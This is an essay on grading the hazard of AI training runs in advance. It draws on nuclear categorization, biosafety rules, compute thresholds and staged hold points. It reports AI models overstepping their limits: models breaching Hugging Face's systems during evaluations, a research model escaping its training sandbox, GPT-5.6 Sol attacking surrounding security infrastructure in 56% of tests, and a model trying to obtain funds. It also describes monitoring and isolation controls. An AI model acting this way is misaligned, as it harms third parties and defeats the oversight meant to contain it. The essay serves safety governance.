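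Even a finished model's score can understate what it can do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) measured how few parameters need to be trained to bring out an ability. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So a large rise in a test score after training doesn't necessarily mean the training taught the model much.

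*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that two models can both fail a task when asked directly, one because it lacks the ability and the other because nobody has elicited it. The second model might need very little data or compute to succeed, so people with few resources could make it dangerous. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence of safety unless testers have seriously tried to elicit the ability.

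They also have to use a method that works. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to show an ability only when given a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, did not. The paper notes that people have sometimes found latent abilities long after a model's release.

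### What the developers of Mythos Preview and Astra foresaw

The developers of two 2026 models published accounts of how they discovered the models' hacking abilities, which allow a partial test of advance grading. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described signs early in training that the model would probably have "very strong general capabilities". Anthropic was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February.

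Anthropic had therefore foreseen a powerful model, at least once training had begun. It says it discovered the leap in hacking ability through testing. Without human help, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic decided to offer the model only to selected partners for defensive work. Its account of that decision includes no earlier forecast of hacking ability, so the published record doesn't establish whether anyone at the company had expected such a leap.

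*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. A rule that raised the hazard grade whenever a developer planned to train a model on hacking during RL would not have raised this model's grade.

Outside evidence suggests that at least the direction of change was predictable. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked hacking ability since 2023, and it called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI compared about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found a major advance in exploit development, the work of turning a known flaw into an attack. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports a UK government assessment that cyber capabilities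 were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Over a year, capabilities would grow eightfold at the faster rate but less than threefold at the slower one, so a forecast that extended the old trend would have predicted progress but badly underestimated its size.

OpenAI's published account of Astra is even less informative about forecasts. The company's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets capability thresholds, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either develop working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level. The conclusion rested on expert assessments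 and internal evaluations from "the past few days".

After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it the first model the company has placed at the Critical level. Neither announcement gives a forecast from before Astra's training, so outsiders can't tell how much the result surprised the company.

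But OpenAI had reasons to expect a higher rating at some point. In February it had deployed the first model that it treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. In biology, it had set out new safeguards in June 2025, while its models were still approaching the High level. For Astra, by contrast, the announced tightening of controls came after the test results. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, so some of that work had been running, or was due to run, under controls the company now considered too weak.

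Both cases support a limited version of the objection. The developers could see their models getting stronger, and outsiders could see hacking ability improving, but testing established the level that mattered for controls. The cases aren't evidence that forecasting was impossible, because neither company has published a serious forecast that then failed.

### Harm before release

AI models can cause harm before release, and containment can fail during training. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during OpenAI's internal evaluations. On 20 September, a research model reached outside its training sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it.

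Astra was not involved in the July breach. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the models that were involved had a lower rating or none. A rule reserving strict isolation for models at the top level would not have covered them. A model can break into another company's computers well before it can defeat many hardened targets on its own, so a developer has to assess what the model could do to the systems within its reach.

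Some safeguards that might have helped were not in place during research. According to OpenAI, retrospective testing suggests that the protections it then used for customers would have prevented the breach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring had concentrated on frontier RL runs and internal deployments, and had not covered every training run and evaluation that used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that it had rated High.

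Faster monitoring shortens the delay between a surprise and the response but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging worrying activity. For a likely violation of an important security boundary, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. Up to an hour could therefore pass between the flag and the pause. Software can do a great deal in that time, so prevention has to come mostly from isolation that is already in place when the work starts.

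Anthropic also had incidents, identifying three in a review of 141,006 runs, according to a follow-up letter from the office of US congressman Greg Casar. His office asks whether Anthropic can confirm that there were no others, and which models and kinds of evaluation the review covered. It also asks how one Anthropic model tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding. The letter shows that OpenAI was not the only company with such incidents, but without answers to those questions, three in 141,006 can't serve as a reliable rate for the industry or even for Anthropic.

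Testing only finished models would come too late to prevent these harms. The tests themselves can also be dangerous, and the July breach happened during one. To learn whether a model can hack, a developer has to give it tools and a difficult target, which could also let it do damage. The developer therefore has to choose controls for the evaluation before knowing the result.

Premise 4 is that harm can occur before anyone notices the surprise. The incidents firmly establish that harm can occur before release. They are less clear evidence of surprise, because the agents that breached Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so OpenAI must have expected them to have some skill at hacking. It evidently had not prepared for them to use that skill on somebody else's systems.

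### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capabilities are what it can do when it tries, and its propensities are what it tends to do when it has the chance. A developer can be right about one and wrong about the other, and the forecasts from smaller models covered only capabilities.

Astra is considerably better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it overstepped less often in a test that OpenAI built after the July breach. The test used very hard hacking tasks and gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes ranging from pretraining to more careful grading of the model's behaviour during RL.

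The zero is encouraging, but it can't show that Astra will never overstep. If a model makes no attempt in 100 tests, its true rate could still be about 3%. Detecting rare behaviour takes far more tests. If a model caused an incident once in every 47,000 runs, roughly the rate that Anthropic's three cases would imply, a developer who tested it 1,000 times would have a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Capability is easier to establish in this respect, since one working attack proves that a model can carry it out.

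A model that misbehaves less often than its predecessor can still be more dangerous overall. If it oversteps half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, expected harm is five times as high. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by essentially every available measure, but still warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because of its skill. A grader can't offset a rise in capability with good average behaviour without some evidence about the worst cases.

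The two kinds of surprise call for different responses. If a model turns out to be more capable than expected, the developer can protect the weights better and restrict access, which makes sense even if the model behaves perfectly. If a model starts to ignore limits, the developer needs to monitor it more closely and probably has to change the RL rewards. Limits on tools and networks help in both cases, so they are the safest controls to impose before anyone knows which surprise will occur.

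In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised the possibility that both capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale. The warning deserves some weight because Anthropic has access to unreleased models, but a grader can't use it to predict which change will occur or at what scale. In the same report, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The estimate changed after the incidents, too late to affect the controls on the work that had caused them.

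## Grading by the worst plausible outcome instead of a forecast

Safety engineers often grade an activity's hazard without forecasting what will happen. They work out the most harm the activity could plausibly do and choose controls to match, so the grade depends on which outcomes they can rule out. This practice conflicts with the objection's first premise, that an advance grade is only as good as the forecast of what the run will produce.

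### The inventory rule for nuclear facilities

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (DOE-STD-1027, 2018) grades most facilities by the radioactive material they hold. An accident at a Category 1 facility, such as a large research reactor, could have significant consequences beyond the site. At a Category 2 facility, significant consequences would stay on the site, and at a Category 3 facility they would be local.

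Each radioactive material has a threshold quantity for Categories 2 and 3. For Category 2, it is the amount that, if it escaped, would give a person just under 300 metres away a radiation dose of 1 rem. For Category 3, it is the amount that would give 10 rem at 30 metres. If a building holds several materials, analysts add up the ratios

S = Q₁/T₁ + Q₂/T₂ + …

where Q is the amount of each material and T is its threshold quantity. The building belongs in the category if S is 1 or more. With 60% of the threshold quantity of one material and 50% of another, S is 1.1, so the building qualifies even though neither material would be enough alone.

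Several rules make this an upper bound. If the stock varies over time, analysts use the maximum. When they study possible accidents, they assume no preventive or protective controls exist. The standard also advises against dismissing a physically possible accident just because its estimated likelihood is below a cutoff such as one in a million per year.

A nuclear chain reaction is abrupt, as some AI capabilities are, and it can start only above a certain mass of plutonium or similar material. Graders don't have to forecast whether one will start. A facility that holds more than the published mass limits goes into Category 2 unless analysts can show, without relying on engineered safeguards inside the building, that the amount, form or separation of the material makes a chain reaction impossible. Graders can therefore assess a sudden effect in advance if somebody knows a quantity below which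 it can't occur. Physicists know this quantity for plutonium, but no equivalent is known for AI hacking capabilities.

The initial category comes from a quick screening, and a fuller hazard analysis can raise or lower it. For example, the default Category 3 threshold for phosphorus-32 assumes that an accident would release half of the material. If a laboratory keeps it in a form that would release only 1%, the threshold can rise fiftyfold.

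A grade that is too low is harder to discover than one that is too high. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the department's nuclear safety, warned that analysts may miss necessary controls at a facility whose category is too low, because a lower category requires less analysis. An AI developer would have the same problem, because a run with a low grade would get fewer of the tests that could show the grade was wrong.

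### What could serve as the inventory of a training run

The nuclear rule works because a building can't release more material than it holds. To apply the same approach to AI, a grader needs a quantity that is known when training starts and limits what the finished model could do. Compute is the obvious candidate, since a developer has to reserve the chips in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe compute as reasonably straightforward to estimate, but also as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

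Compute thresholds lack the physical basis of threshold quantities for hazardous materials. Scientists can calculate how far a gram of material would spread and what dose a bystander would receive, but they have no way to convert FLOP into harm. Legislators have instead chosen round numbers with existing models in mind. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, notes that the EU's threshold reflects the technology of 2023.

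Another idea in the nuclear standard may carry over better. Analysts list the radioactive material separately from the energy sources, such as fires, that could disperse it. In a training run, the model's abilities correspond to the material, and its tools and network connections to the energy sources. The developer doesn't know the abilities on the first day but does decide which tools and connections the model will get.

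### The legal thresholds

The EU's AI Act already requires something close to an advance grade. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate total training compute before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks; otherwise, they should keep tracking compute in case the total changes. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

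It is unclear how far this applies to research that never becomes a product. The Act's definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market, but Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release.

California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Under California's SB 53, the total includes later fine-tuning and RL, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists publishing and reporting as the main duties. New York's RAISE Act counts compute the same way. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers a developer who has started training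 a model and "intends to use" that much compute, so it can apply from the first day of training. The heavier duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the act's starting date as 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, work to assess and reduce risks, incident reports, adequate cybersecurity |
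| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | A published safety framework, a report before release, risk assessments sent to the state's emergency office, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar documents, summaries of risk from internal use every three months, incident reports within 72 hours |

Neither state law specifies how a developer must isolate a run or who must approve it. Large developers define their own capability thresholds, describe the safeguards that go with them, and do the grading themselves. The laws use compute mostly to determine which companies need a grading scheme, and compute is better suited to that than to measuring danger.

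The European class also differs from a hazard grade because it is relative. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no less dangerous after another developer releases a stronger one.

### Why compute is a poor upper bound

An upper bound must hold for the most efficient developer, and efficiency keeps improving. Suppose better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to catch the same ability.

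Political pressure in Europe has instead favored raising the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Complaints that the threshold is too low and that it is too high can both be fair. It no longer identifies only the most advanced models, because companies are buying more compute. It also fails as a limit on danger, since better algorithms make models below it more capable.

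RL is a problem for the legal compute total even when the law counts it, because the total treats an operation spent on RL as equal to one spent on pretraining. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that an RL operation can add far more to a particular ability. The total also leaves out the compute people use when they run the finished model and let it reason for longer.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, widens the gap because the new model can gain much of the stronger model's ability with a small share of its compute. New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition has no such clause. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on the outputs of one that used 10²⁶ is now well below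 the threshold, regardless of its capabilities.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued that the relation between training compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models kept outperforming larger, older ones, and better data or extra compute when answering could greatly improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute. She concluded that governments' existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments used compute anyway, she wanted the thresholds to adjust over time and form part of a broader risk index.

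Her critique is convincing against a fixed number of FLOP, but it doesn't rule out other upper bounds. A developer could assume that the planned model will at least match the strongest model anyone has built with similar effective compute, then add a margin for recent progress, heavy RL and good tools. The curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted is a rough version of this bound. Mathematics scores kept rising above the curve, so even a careful bound would sometimes be too low. Such a bound is an estimate of the worst plausible outcome, without the physical guarantee that an inventory of plutonium provides.

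OpenAI already applies similar reasoning to models it has trained. Its governance framework treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The company has also treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but could not rule it out. A grade assigned before training could follow the same rule, so that a run stays in the higher class until the developer has evidence for a lower one.

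### When strict controls are worth their cost

A short calculation shows how little the grader needs to know. Let c be the extra cost of strict controls, p the chance that the run has a dangerous outcome under ordinary controls, H the harm if it does, and e the share of that harm the strict controls would prevent. Strict controls are worth having when

p × H × e > c

so the break-even chance is c/(H × e).

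OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to compute. On a run with $250 million of compute, that would be $50 million. If the harm would be $100 billion and the controls would prevent half of it, the break-even chance is

$50 million / ($100 billion × 0.5) = 0.1%

A developer who can't tell whether the chance is 1% or 20% knows very little about the model, but should use strict controls either way. The table gives the break-even chance for other values, with the cost still at $50 million:

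| Harm | Controls prevent half | Controls prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | 50% |
| $10 billion | 1% | 5% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| $10 trillion | 0.001% | 0.005% |

The top row uses the property damage threshold for catastrophic risk in New York's law. At that level, ordinary caution may well be enough. The case for strict controls depends on much larger harms.

Uncertainty about p usually strengthens the case for strict controls. Suppose experts think the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Expected harm is proportional to p, so the relevant figure is the ordinary average, 0.505%, rather than the logarithmic midpoint of 0.1%, at which the controls would only break even. At 0.505%, strict controls would prevent about $250 million of expected harm, five times their cost. Almost all of that harm comes from the 1% estimate. If the experts were certain that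 the chance was below 0.05%, their remaining uncertainty would not justify the controls.

The other inputs are as doubtful as p. Compute may be the smallest part of c. If strict controls delay a leading company's model by two months and cost it $5 billion in sales, the break-even chance rises from 0.1% to 10%. It is even harder to estimate e, since few of these controls have been tried on a model as capable as the ones they are meant for. If a control looks strict but doesn't work, e is zero and no value of p can justify paying for it.

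A developer that expected to pay for only $5 billion of the $100 billion of harm would have a break-even chance of 2%, twenty times the figure for society as a whole. This is a good reason not to leave the grade entirely to the developer.

The calculation still contains a forecast, because somebody has to judge p, so the first premise isn't simply false. But the forecast can be less accurate. Predicting whether a model will solve 46% or 50% of a set of hacking tasks is difficult. Judging whether the chance of a disaster is above one in a thousand is also uncertain, but for many runs the chance will be far above or far below that threshold.

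### If every frontier run lands in the top class

Worst-case grading has a serious weakness when the worst plausible harm is very large. If that harm is $10 trillion, strict controls are worth their cost even if the chance of it is only 0.001%, and no developer can show that the chance for a frontier run is lower. Every frontier run therefore goes into the top class, and the grade doesn't help decide which runs need the most care.

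Grading runs by their worst plausible outcome could put them all in the same class, which would be expensive and hard to staff. If controls cost $50 million per run, twenty runs a year would require $1 billion of controls, and only a limited number of people in the industry can secure a large computing cluster. Companies would also press for easier requirements in a class that contained all their work. If they succeeded, the most dangerous run would get the same weakened controls as the rest.

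It may be correct for many runs to receive the top grade. If all frontier runs produce weights worth stealing, they should all have strong protection, and the grade still separates them from thousands of smaller runs. But developers also need finer distinctions to decide where to assign their best people.

One option is to grade each kind of harm separately. OpenAI's framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for weapons such as biological ones, and for loss of control, although it describes the loss-of-control tiers as largely exploratory. A model could be in the top tier for hacking and the middle one for biology. The EU's code of practice, which METR quotes, requires companies that sign it to define at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a more dangerous model can still get a higher grade.

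On the first day of a run, worst-case reasoning gives a developer few reasons to grade it below the top tier. The best reasons probably come from what goes into the run. A model might be much smaller than one the developer has tested thoroughly, with the same recipe and tools. Or the developer might have removed research on pathogens from the training text. The nuclear standard similarly gives credit for limits on what enters a building when the hazard is a chain reaction. For an AI run, the credit should depend on tests showing that the filtering works, and it should be smaller if someone who stole the model could easily train the missing knowledge back in.

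Grading by stage and tool access looks more useful because it relies on facts the developer controls. During pretraining, the main danger is theft, which calls for the highest class of security but little isolation of the model's actions. Once the model gets a command line and a network connection in the RL stage, the run needs a higher isolation class. A run that trains the same model to write proofs, with no outside connection, could stay in a lower isolation class.

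The nuclear standard's rules for grading parts of a site separately suggest how strict the separation should be. In the initial screening, structures can be graded separately only if they share no ventilation or process piping and a fire in one cannot make the other fail. For a training cluster, the equivalent might be sharing no passwords, administrator accounts or network routes with the rest of the company. The failure of OpenAI's training sandbox in September 2026 suggests that the developer would have to demonstrate this separation, not just assert it.

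Developers can also start with a high grade and lower it when they have evidence. The European rules allow a version of this. A developer above the compute threshold may argue that its model will not have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission's guidelines ask for actual or forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Planned safeguards don't count as a reason for a lower class, much as nuclear analysts assess an accident as if there were no controls. This limited role suits forecasts, because a poor one only leaves the run in the higher class.

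In the earlier example, the average chance of a dangerous outcome was about 0.5%. If good tests lowered it to 0.02%, strict controls would cost $50 million but prevent only $10 million of expected harm, so the developer could drop them for a net saving of $40 million. An early test with a one-in-four chance of giving that result would be worth up to $10 million. The test must involve serious attempts to elicit the model's capabilities. Since the developer gains from a lower grade, somebody else should probably judge the evidence.

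### The "reasonably anticipated" standard in biology

Biologists have faced a similar question, because an experiment can produce an organism more dangerous than the one it started with. US policy has fallen between forecasting and worst-case grading. From 2012, the federal government required review of any experiment on one of 15 dangerous agents if it produced, aimed to produce or could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce one of seven kinds of effect, such as making a vaccine less effective.

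A US policy issued in 2024 widened the list of agents and defined "reasonably anticipated". An outcome meets the definition if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they aren't confident that it will happen. The definition excludes outcomes they consider technically possible but highly unlikely. Many experts would call a 0.5% chance highly unlikely, although it was five times the chance needed to justify strict controls in the calculation above.

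This standard can miss some hazards, as an Australian experiment showed. Jackson and colleagues (*Journal of Virology*, 2001) wanted to control mouse plagues with a virus that would make mice infertile. They added a gene for an immune-signalling protein to mousepox virus, hoping for a stronger antibody response. Instead, the altered virus suppressed an important part of the immune response. It killed mice from a strain that normally resists mousepox and many mice that had recently been vaccinated.

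Mousepox does not infect people, but the result raised fears that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way. The researchers had not aimed for that result. The 2012 policy would not have flagged the experiment in advance, even if it had been in force in Australia at the time, because mousepox was not one of its 15 agents.

Two immunologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in the same journal later that year that the result could have been predicted from earlier studies of the gene and of immunity to poxviruses. If they were right, the experiment is evidence that a team's forecast can miss a danger that other specialists would have noticed. Outside reviewers looking for the worst plausible result might have caught this one.

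Worst-case grading would have had limits here too. A rule strict enough to catch the experiment might put all work that adds an immune gene to a virus in the top class, though most of it is harmless. Better containment would have done little about the main danger, which was the knowledge that the change worked. In the calculation, e would therefore have been small for physical controls and larger for a review of what to publish.

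The US rules have been unsettled since 5 May 2025, when an executive order directed the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The policy was due to take effect the next day. The 2024 definition is therefore a better guide to how the standard works than to what laboratories must do now. The order defines dangerous research partly by whether it will "seek or achieve" certain effects, including disrupting immunity. The mousepox experiment was not meant to disrupt immunity, so it would have met that part of the definition only once the mice had died.

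## Whether staged hold points can replace prediction

Worst-case grading puts most frontier runs in the top hazard class at the start, because a developer can rule out very little before the model exists. The developer can learn more by training for a while, stopping, and testing the checkpoint. Such a stop is a hold point if the plan specifies it in advance, along with the evidence someone must review before training continues. Construction firms use the same term for stops such as an inspection of the steel bars in a foundation before concrete covers them.

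Hold points still require prediction, but only one step at a time. Before each step, the developer has to know that its current controls can handle whatever model the next stretch of training produces. It doesn't have to know at the start of the run what the finished model will be able to do.

### What a hold point needs

Testers need to measure something that changes before a dangerous ability appears. For hacking, this could be a model's reliability on the separate steps of an attack. If a dangerous ability has no such precursor, or nobody knows what the precursor is, the model will pass every test until the ability appears.

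The next hold point must also come before the model could become dangerous. Placing it requires an estimate of how fast capability grows, and such forecasts have been most accurate over small increases in compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first half of an RL run, and these predicted the second half well, over a doubling of compute.

Testing a checkpoint takes time, and if training continues meanwhile, the results describe an older model. Suppose tests take 14 days and the RL stage uses the same amount of compute each day. When the results arrive, the model will have had about 1.2 times as much RL compute as the tested checkpoint if that checkpoint was from day 60 (74/60), and 3.8 times as much if it was from day 5 (19/5). Early in the RL stage, the developer should therefore halt the run during tests or count the waiting time as part of the step.

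Finally, somebody must be able to stop the run. The software has to halt it on command, and the person giving the command needs the authority to delay an expensive project.

Writing down the expected result before each test also helps. If a developer predicted a score between 40 and 44 and the checkpoint scores 52, the developer has misunderstood something about the run and has good reason to stop and find out what, even if the dangerous level is 80.

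### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on 2 December 1942. It was a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a University of Chicago football field, and it had no radiation shield or cooling system. Starting it in a large city was reasonable only because the physicists could approach the chain reaction gradually.

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split others. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If k is below 1, every chain dies out, and a single starting neutron leads to a total of

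1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons. That is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. Detectors therefore show a strong rise well before the reaction can sustain itself, and after each change the reading settles at a new level. Once k exceeds 1, the reading keeps climbing.

The inverse of the formula's total is 1 − k, which falls to zero when the chain reaction becomes self-sustaining. While building the pile, the physicists plotted a quantity of this kind after adding layers and extended the line to estimate which layer would bring the pile to that point.

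On the day, George Weil pulled the last control rod out in stages. The rod absorbed neutrons, so each withdrawal raised k. Before each withdrawal, Fermi calculated where the pen on the chart recorder would level off, then checked whether it did. Before lunch, a safety rod dropped into the pile automatically because someone had set its trigger too low. In the afternoon, Fermi announced that after the next withdrawal the pen would climb without levelling off. It did, and the team ran the pile for 28 minutes at about half a watt before shutting it down.

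The physicists had time to react because, fortunately, a little under 1% of the neutrons from uranium fission emerge seconds or even a minute after the nucleus splits. In the usual account, k reached about 1.0006 and the reading doubled roughly every two minutes. If all the neutrons had emerged at once and each generation had taken a thousandth of a second, the reading would have doubled in about a second. The team also had several ways to stop the reaction, including an emergency rod that a man with an axe could drop by cutting its rope.

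Fermi still needed a theory to predict where the pen would settle. If it had settled well above his mark, he would have learned that the theory was wrong while k was still below 1, and could have put the rod back. AI developers can copy this procedure, but they know of no quantity that reaches zero when a model becomes able to break into a hardened network. They have to extrapolate from earlier models and checkpoints, so they need a wider margin than Fermi did.

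### Castle Bravo

The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected about 6 megatons, but it released about 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium fuses easily with the deuterium in the fuel. The designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. This reaction supplied extra tritium for fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the bomb's uranium.

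Planners had based the danger zone on the smaller explosion. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat outside the zone, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. One of its 23 crew members died later that year.

The explosion was over in far less than a second, so nobody could have paused it at 8 megatons, taken readings and decided whether to continue. The useful hold point was before the test, when a laboratory could have fired fast neutrons at a small sample of lithium-7 and measured the tritium produced. But somebody would first have had to suspect that lithium-7 could act as fuel. A planner using worst-case grading would not have needed that suspicion, and could have counted all the lithium as possible fuel and cleared a larger area.

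A training run is more like the pile in its timing, because it lasts weeks or months and engineers can halt it between updates and keep the checkpoint. It resembles Castle Bravo in that an ingredient developers consider harmless can have an effect they didn't forecast. For example, Mythos Preview's hacking skill emerged without any training on security tasks. Trying each new ingredient in a small run first is the nearest equivalent of the laboratory test on lithium-7, though a small model may not show the effect.

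### How far apart the stops should be

The distance between stops determines how much room a developer must leave below the dangerous level. Let g be the number of points by which capability rises for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and r the increase in effective compute between stops. Let m be the measurement error and u the further gain that users or attackers might later get through better elicitation. The safety margin is then

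M = g × log₁₀(r) + m + u

Suppose capability rises 10 index points per tenfold increase in compute, and the developer tests after every fourfold increase. Since log₁₀(4) is about 0.6, the model can gain about 6 points between tests. Adding 3 points for measurement error and 5 for later elicitation brings the required margin to about 14 points.

If the dangerous level is 170, training can continue under the existing controls only if the measured score is below 156. A model that scores just under 156 may really be at 159 and could reach 165 by the next stop. Someone with better tools could then raise it to 170.

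Testing twice as often, in terms of doublings, helps less than one might hope:

| Effective compute between stops | Growth between stops | Safety margin | Effective compute the margin represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 10 points | 18 points | 63 times |
| Fourfold | 6 points | 14 points | 25 times |
| Twofold | 3 points | 11 points | 13 times |
| Continuous testing | 0 points | 8 points | 6 times |

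Going from fourfold to twofold steps lowers the margin by only 3 points, because measurement error and elicitation don't depend on the spacing. A developer could lower it by the same amount by improving elicitation at each hold point until later users could add only 2 points instead of 5.

Stopping more often also takes more time. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, a developer testing at every fourfold step stops 3 times, at 4, 16 and 64 times the starting amount. With twofold steps it stops 6 times. If each stop lasts two weeks, the fourfold steps add 6 weeks of waiting and the twofold steps add 12. Developers could shorten the wait by spacing the stops widely while scores are low and more closely as scores approach the limit. Fermi had a similar reason to move carefully as k approached 1, because raising k from 0.90 to 0.91 increases the total number of neutrons by about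 a ninth, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it.

The margin depends heavily on the growth rate, g. If a new RL method doubles g to 20 points per tenfold increase, the model can gain 12 points in a fourfold step, and the margin should be 20. A developer still using a margin of 14 could overshoot the dangerous level by 6 points. It might notice the change after one step, because the score would have risen by 12 points instead of the predicted 6, but that step might already have taken the model past the dangerous level.

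Effective compute is also hard to calculate once training includes RL, because nobody knows how many pretraining operations one RL operation is worth. A schedule based on pretraining compute alone would have had no stop between GPT-4o and o3, despite the 22-point jump. Developers therefore need some stops that don't depend on compute, such as before the RL stage, before the model first gets tools, and after a fixed number of days.

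### Intervals in company policies and the EU code

Early company policies scheduled tests by increases in effective compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer between the level that triggered a warning and the level it considered dangerous. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

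On the invented trend of 10 points per tenfold increase, Anthropic's sixfold buffer is worth 7.8 points. A fourfold step uses 6 of them, leaving less than 2 to cover both measurement error and later elicitation. The buffer may have been adequate if Anthropic's tests elicited nearly everything a model could do, but later evidence on how much ability light fine-tuning can bring out suggests it may be too small.

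The companies later loosened the intervals. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold increase as one sign that a model needed a full assessment, but replaced the three-month limit with six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Its February 2026 policy relies on risk reports every three to six months. In February 2025 Google DeepMind dropped the sixfold figure and promised regular evaluations, and OpenAI dropped its twofold interval in its 2025 framework.

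There were good reasons to move away from fixed compute intervals. They can force a company to repeat tests when little has changed, and a compute threshold doesn't capture a sudden improvement from RL. But outsiders could ask a yes-or-no question about whether a company had tested at a fourfold increase in compute. It is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to test regularly.

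The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to describe and justify the trigger points at which they will run lighter tests between full risk assessments. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute a model uses to answer, or the model's "affordances", meaning its tools and connections. These options suit the RL stage much better than compute alone, since a company can require a test before a model gets access to a command line.

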